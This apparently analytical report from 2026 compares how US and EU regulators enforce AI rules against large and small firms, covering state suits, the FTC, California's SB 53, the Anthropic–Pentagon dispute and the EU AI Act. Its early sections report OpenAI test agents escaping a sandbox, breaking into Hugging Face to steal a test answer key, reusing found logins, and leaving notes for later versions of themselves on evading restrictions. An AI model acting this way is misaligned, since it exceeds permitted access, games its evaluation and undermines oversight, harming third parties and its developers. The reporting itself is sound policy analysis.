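In July an incident during testing at OpenAI brought in many more enforcers. The company was measuring how well agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting such attacks, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Iowa Attorney General (2026), a letter to OpenAI that the attorneys general of 14 other states also signed, an agent exploited a software flaw to escape and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answer key to its test. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 actions, and the agent also used logins it had found online to enter four other services.

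Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which OpenAI had not noticed, and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI then worked out that its own system was responsible. According to Xinhua's report on California's later complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or applications.

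OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Less than two weeks later, the 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and to stop all such tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They also listed warning signs that the company had allegedly missed, such as notes that one agent had apparently left in OpenAI's systems for later versions of itself, explaining how to get around the company's restrictions.

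Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting harm to minors spread. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the states filed separately, in their own courts, so that local juries would hear the cases. They are seeking civil penalties, the deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat.

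Arizona's suit illustrates how broadly consumer law can be applied. It accuses OpenAI of lying about safety and human oversight, concealing design features that foster dependence, and giving unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its testing environments and hiding the hacking that resulted. According to Boone, OpenAI responded to the state suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

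The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued. A source told Curi that the agency would later send demands to other AI organisations and planned to compel top executives to testify. Curi reported that when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received the same demand but did not name them. If the FTC does send more demands, Anthropic's complaint that the government singles it out will be easier to test, because its treatment can be compared with that of other companies.

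The inquiry fits poorly with the dual approach, since investigating agents that hack websites looks like investigating what AI can do. The FTC can reconcile the two by asking only whether the companies told the truth about their safeguards, which would make the laboratories' case a larger version of DoNotPay's.

### California's safety law and its suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53, a law written for the most advanced AI systems, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful of companies have done. These developers must report certain safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about their compliance. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law treats a risk as catastrophic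 if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Under SB 53, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can seek that penalty. SB 53 does not cover small developers, so any future cases will be against very large companies, even if the state enforces the law evenly.

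The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

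Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its wording ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

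This dispute would be hard for a court to settle because it depends on what OpenAI meant by a sentence it wrote, and on a technical judgment its staff made with imperfect tests. OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but it also allowed the release to go ahead. If a developer can reinterpret its promises after a complaint, those promises do little to constrain it.

The second complaint, in September, is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. It committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier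 for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI did publish evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face intrusion had just illustrated.

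The second complaint looks stronger than the first because anyone can check whether the reports that accompany OpenAI's models contain the tiers. OpenAI might still have a defence if its framework commits it to assigning the tiers but not to publishing them. Even a complete defeat would cost the company little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier separately. Florida's estimate of the company's value is about 70,000 times the larger figure.

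In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first complaint. The Midas Project cannot itself sue OpenAI under SB 53.

SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Their access to five datasets was also far from a catastrophe as the law defines it. SB 53 also covers models that use deception to escape their developer's controls, but only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

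The legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 the following year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Either way, the gap is in the law, not in how the attorney general enforced it.

California sued OpenAI in November under general laws that apply to every business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers the claim that OpenAI misled people by promising secure testing environments and constant monitoring. Public nuisance covers the danger to people who had never read those promises, and lets the state ask a court to order OpenAI to remove that danger. California is seeking penalties,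 restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations.

The complaint describes a pattern rather than a single accident. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It says OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. Agents also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

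California also says that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. This disagreement matters to OpenAI's objection that California singled it out, because if other laboratories answered the state's questions fully and OpenAI did not, the state had a legitimate reason to sue OpenAI alone.

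### How far size explains the pattern

Almost every finished case in the table involves a small firm, but most of the cases against large firms are too new to have ended. The FTC needed about seven months to settle with Air AI, eight with Ecommerce Empire Builders and thirteen to close FBA Machine. In early December 2026, Florida's suit was six months old, the eight states' suits were less than two months old, and California's was less than three weeks old. The lack of any penalty against OpenAI is not yet a sign of leniency, but it would become one if these suits took years and ended in small settlements while officials went on closing small firms within months.

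Officials may have started with small firms because fraud by small firms is easier to prove. Against DoNotPay, the FTC mainly had to prove that the testing had never happened. In the online-shop cases, it could compare the promised income with customers' bank balances. Florida, by contrast, has to prove that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to deaths. California has to prove what OpenAI knew about the weaknesses of its test environment, and the state says OpenAI is withholding the documents needed to do so.

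That explanation fits the online-shop schemes very well but DoNotPay less well, because large companies also make bold claims about expertise. Florida's complaint quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which sounds at least as bold as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC has announced no case over Altman's phrase. A defender of the FTC could answer that DoNotPay promised a specific professional service, including valid legal documents, without testing it, while OpenAI publishes test results that compare its systems with human experts. A court might also dismiss Altman's phrase as a boast that nobody takes literally. The comparison does not prove favouritism, but it is closer than one between DoNotPay's advertising and OpenAI's cyberattack.

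The most natural explanation for the choice of laboratories is that officials pursued companies whose failures had been disclosed, which may not be the companies that behaved worst. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and the letter from 15 states followed in August and California's investigation in September. In early October, days before the FTC sent its demands, the White House's Super Intelligence Force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

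Disclosure cannot explain Florida's suit, which came seven weeks before the Hugging Face announcement, or the eight states' claims about children. ChatGPT's popularity explains these better. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13, and a product with that many users will draw more complaints than a small competitor's product even if it is no more dangerous per user. States have also sued over other large companies' products, as Virginia and Oregon did over Grok.

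The effect of company size also cannot be separated from the effect of time, because nearly all the small firms faced action before the middle of 2026 and nearly all the large laboratories after it. Between the two groups of cases, a new administration took office, the FTC changed its reading of the law in Rytr's favour, and AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers. Any of these could explain why officials now pursue different companies for different conduct. The FTC's promised demands to other AI organisations could provide better comparisons if the agency includes less famous ones and discloses whom it has questioned.

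## Claims of political targeting

Anthropic says federal officials have punished it for its views on AI safety, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that regulators go easy on powerful companies. Retaliatory enforcement is wrongful because of the official's motive, so Anthropic could win without showing that a similar company was treated better. But if a rival did the same thing and went unpunished, that would be evidence of the motive.

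### The legal test for retaliation

Under the test that federal courts in California apply, a company must show that it engaged in activity the First Amendment protects, such as criticising the government; that the official response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity; and that the activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway, but proving that it could have done so is not enough.

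This burden is easier to meet than the one *Armstrong* places on criminal defendants who allege selective prosecution, because a company can rely on what officials said and when they said it.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered claims against Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had threatened the insurance market Lloyd's with sanctions unless it dropped gun groups, and had offered to overlook unrelated violations if it did. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarises the ruling as saying that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten enforcement to punish its advocacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of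 Private Speech* (2024) describes this as a line between persuasion and coercion.

Some of the insurance at issue violated New York law, but the Court held that this did not shield Vullo. So an official who has a sound case against a company can still violate the Constitution by using that case to punish or suppress someone's speech.

### The contract dispute

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Its terms with Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief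 executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He made similar arguments in a public essay in January and a newspaper interview in February.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

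The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

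| | 2010 law on defense purchasing | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on retaliation and lack of notice | Anthropic lost |

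### The security argument and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon argues that because buyers can see little of what happens inside an AI model, a supplier could train its next model to refuse or badly perform work the supplier disapproves of, and testers might not notice. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the current Claude was safe, because the military would need a very different model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

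The Pentagon also cited Anthropic's conduct, including Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon argued that letting the contract expire would not remove the risk, because Claude could still reach Pentagon systems through subcontractors.

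Supporters also argue that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but cannot remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backs Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The restrictions were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered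 to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could just not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs.

The two sides disagree most about what officials may infer from a supplier's opinions. When a company says publicly that it cannot "in good conscience" allow some use, the buyer learns something about how its next model might behave. An official could consider that statement without wanting to punish the company for it. But if public disagreement is enough to make a supplier untrustworthy, any contractor that criticises the government becomes a security risk.

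### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had retaliated. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech, so the argument was mainly about motive. Lin relied heavily on officials' statements. Michael's four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the decision.

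The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret facility clearance and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military, which would make little sense if he considered it a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left its distrust of the company as the only basis for the designation.

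Lin also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

The evidence of punishment is strongest for Hegseth's order to other companies. Fear of tampered military software cannot explain why a uniform maker was forbidden to use Claude for its invoices, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the order. The order also resembles the conduct alleged in *Vullo*, because Hegseth used his power over third parties to isolate a critic. The evidence is less clear for the narrower designation, because Anthropic refused the terms and publicly criticised them at about the same time.

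The appeals court considered only the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on national security and found that Hegseth had not exceeded constitutional limits.

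Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority had treated a supplier's open insistence on its contract as a form of manipulation. Her dissent interpreted the statute, so it gives Anthropic's retaliation claim little direct support.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the request as pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case,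 because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Export controls and the prospectus

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

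The concern appears to have been a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, though the evidence is second-hand. The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down* reports an objection from Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode. He said that new jailbreaks will always appear and that the normal response is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw. He added that withdrawing the models also hurts the defenders who use them to find weaknesses.

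Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington arguing against the controls, Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building". His hostility is well documented, but he does not run the Commerce Department. The end of the controls does not settle the motive either, because officials might lift a justified restriction once a company had fixed the flaw, or abandon one they could not defend.

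Anthropic included these disputes in the prospectus for its share offering, which it made public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that speaking out on AI policy might expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company also said that its views had already drawn "criticism from influential political figures", and that officials might apply rules to it selectively, treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions, or take enforcement action that similar rivals would not face.

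None of this is evidence that any official has enforced a rule selectively. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to list whatever might happen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of such risks in a filing of roughly 300. The statement that political figures have criticised the company can be checked, but the warning about disproportionate action is a forecast, made while the company was suing the government on the same theory. The warning does show that Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to mention to prospective investors.

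### Looking for comparators

Most of the Pentagon's other suppliers are poor comparators for Anthropic because they accepted terms that it refused. Hegseth told the company that they had never raised the concerns that it had.

OpenAI is the most interesting candidate for comparison. It announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion, reportedly with a "safety layer". If that layer contained limits like Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had called a threat when they came from Anthropic. But Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the layer was "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had in substance agreed to what Anthropic refused, and the two cases are not comparable. His criticism therefore weakens what might have been Anthropic's best evidence of unequal treatment.

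Anthropic's own past is a closer comparison, since the Pentagon had tolerated the same restrictions for two years. But the Pentagon's policy had also changed. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts, so Anthropic might have lost its Pentagon business even if it had refused quietly. A quiet refusal seems less likely to have led to a government-wide ban. The best comparison would be a company that refused the new wording without criticising it in public, but the court record does not describe one.

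The record does not show that officials treated Anthropic worse than its main rival, OpenAI, over safety incidents. The FTC sent demands to both companies on the same day, and the states sued OpenAI, not Anthropic. The right comparison for the export controls is a rival model with similar abilities and a similar jailbreak. Researchers have found jailbreaks in models from every leading developer, so Commerce would have to explain why this one needed export controls. A good answer might be that Mythos 5 was much better at cyberattacks than its competitors, which would make the flaw more dangerous.

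### If the same government enforced a safety rule

These disputes were about military purchasing and exports, and nobody accused Anthropic of breaking an AI safety law. They still affect how companies would interpret a safety enforcement case brought by the same administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks. Both groups supported Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the harm, but their fear is plausible.

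A safety regulator depends on companies to admit what their models cannot safely do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and its openness became part of the case against it. A lawyer at another AI lab could reasonably advise colleagues to keep such doubts out of public documents. Lin's ruling might reassure that lawyer somewhat, though the appeals court's ruling would be less reassuring.

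Partisans could read even a well-founded case in opposite ways. If a federal regulator fined Anthropic for reporting an incident late, with clear proof of the date, a Democrat who remembered Trump's posts might assume revenge, while a Republican might see an arrogant company finally being held to the rules it wants for others. If the regulator let Anthropic off with a warning, the Republican might suspect that officials were protecting a company that lobbies for regulation. The roles would be reversed if a Democratic administration fined one of Elon Musk's companies, as two Democratic attorneys general's suits over Grok already suggest.

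The legal argument over Anthropic has followed party lines less closely. The libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed appeals court briefs supporting the company, as did employees of its direct competitors OpenAI and Google. AFPI says that its brief was the only one supporting the government. Conservative commentary was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, took the ruling as confirmation that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with its operations. People who accept that view can regard the designation as an ordinary security decision, even though the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" when he announced the break with the company.

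## European enforcement against large and small firms

American officials accuse the European Union of using rules to punish companies it dislikes, which is much the same accusation Anthropic makes against them. The EU's AI Act is too new to show whether the officials are right. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026 and had fined no provider by early December. Data protection law offers a longer record. European regulators have enforced it against companies of every size since 2018, and some have used it against chatbots.

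### The data protection precedent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Every member state has at least one authority, but a company active in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision.

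Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok had all placed their European headquarters in Ireland, where corporate tax is low and the workforce speaks English. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule spared them parallel investigations in every member state. It also put the Irish regulator in charge of most of the biggest cases in Europe, though Ireland is a small country whose treasury depends heavily on such companies.

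Campaigners soon complained of delay. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that Ireland had left 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to it unresolved. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, but Ireland did not announce its fines until January 2023. The Irish regulator has rejected the charge of leniency, arguing that complex inquiries take time and that it settles many complaints without a formal decision.

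Disagreements between the authorities are better evidence than the delays, because they show how different officials judged the same facts. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. Other authorities objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. The European Data Protection Board required one, and in May 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the GDPR. Ireland may have had defensible legal reasons in each case, but its peers twice thought it far too lenient toward a very large company.

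According to a 2024 Commission report, authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion, and Luxembourg, which fined Amazon, accounted for €746 million. These two small countries, which host large companies, therefore imposed about 84 per cent of the total value. Germany and Spain together issued 3,702 fines, or 55 per cent of the number. Many of the Spanish fines were for shops, landlords and small businesses that had misused security cameras or marketing lists.

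A small Spanish firm's case usually ends quickly. No foreign authority takes part in the decision, and Spanish law takes 20 per cent off the fine for paying early and another 20 per cent for admitting the breach. A multinational can contest an Irish fine for years, and Ireland has collected only a small fraction of the fines it has imposed. Small firms are therefore more likely to have paid their fines, although large companies' fines are much bigger.

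Neither figure is a rate, since nobody knows how many firms break the rules. Fines are rare for everyone. Using the Board's statistics, noyb calculated that on average 1.3 per cent of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, which will apply from 2027. The deadline is normally 15 months, with a possible extension of 12 months.

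### Italy's cases against chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against three chatbots without waiting for Ireland's regulator, because none of the companies behind them had a main establishment in the EU at the time.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the San Francisco start-up behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It gave OpenAI a similar order on 30 March, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

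In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open about it, had failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026, in which case the Garante could appeal only to Italy's highest court, on points of law. OpenAI had meanwhile opened an establishment in Dublin, so the Garante passed its file to the Irish regulator, which now leads on any continuing violations.

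The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for lacking a legal basis, an adequate privacy notice and effective age checks. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what personal data the company collected, and two days later it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

Luka and OpenAI make an unusually good comparison because the Garante applied the same law to similar failings by both companies in the same period. OpenAI's fine was three times as large as Luka's, but its turnover was many times greater, so Luka's fine was heavier relative to its size. OpenAI had also failed to report a breach, which makes this gap harder to explain by seriousness. However, Luka's product, Replika, was built around emotional attachment, and the Garante was particularly worried about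 its effect on children and fragile people. The GDPR supports treating this as a reason for the difference. If the annulment of OpenAI's fine stands, OpenAI will have paid nothing, but because of a court's decision rather than the regulator's.

### How the AI Act calculates fines

The GDPR sets no separate maximum fine for small firms. The AI Act does, but not for every duty. For AI systems, such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot, the maximum for a larger company is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), broadly those with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover, it is whichever is lower.

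Providers of general-purpose models always face the higher figure, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out, because the lower ceiling for SMEs does not extend to them. Take a small company with 40 staff and a turnover of €10 million, and a large one with a turnover of €10 billion:

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Maximum for the small company | Maximum for the large company |
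|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €700,000 (7%) | €700 million (7%) |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | €300,000 (3%) | €300 million (3%) |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100,000 (1%) | €100 million (1%) |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €15 million (150%) | €300 million (3%) |

In the first three rows, the maximum fine is the same share of each company's turnover. In the last row, it could put the small company out of business. If that company trained its own model and sold a chatbot built on it, it could be fined up to €300,000 for not telling users that they were talking to a machine, and up to €15 million for not publishing a summary of its training data. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate, so a small provider would probably pay far less than €15 million. But that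 protection depends on the Commission's judgment, whereas for AI systems the law guarantees it.

### The 2026 simplification package

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment extended several kinds of relief that SMEs already had to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and up to about €150 million in turnover. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, the relief includes capped fines, simpler technical documents and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

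The change lowers the maximum fine for most breaches from €15 million to €3 million for a company with 600 staff and €100 million in turnover. If the company grows to 760 staff with the same turnover, the maximum returns to €15 million. A firm near the threshold might well think this unfair, but its complaint would be about a tiered rule rather than selective enforcement.

The package also postponed the Act's heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys now apply from August 2028. ACT, a trade association that represents small software developers and has drawn much of its funding from Apple, welcomed the delay but pointed out that it does not reduce the cost of compliance. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), ACT cites Commission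 estimates in the hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product and complains that the package left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

One older provision helps established companies. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A start-up that released its first model in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

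### The first four months of model enforcement

The Commission's AI Office has few staff to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the whole office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

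Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that an office this small should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would prioritize enforcement by risk, and most small providers would hear little from Brussels. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also wanted action against the largest companies, and complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence".

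The AI Office's first formal step reached far beyond the leading laboratories. On 24 August it sent requests for information to model providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies before EU regulators. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, had to answer additional questions about how they manage that risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright.

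Asking many companies similar questions at once is a good way to find comparators, because the office will learn about failings that no company has announced. Outsiders cannot yet use the results. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients when she confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It later asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether newer models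 were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers.

A case may fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, the Commission would have to drop the matter, much as California could not use its frontier law against the same intrusion.

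### Rules of procedure

The European Commission adopted its rules for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in July. The rules let officials demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and source code. Officials can also make the provider switch off logs that would record their tests. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

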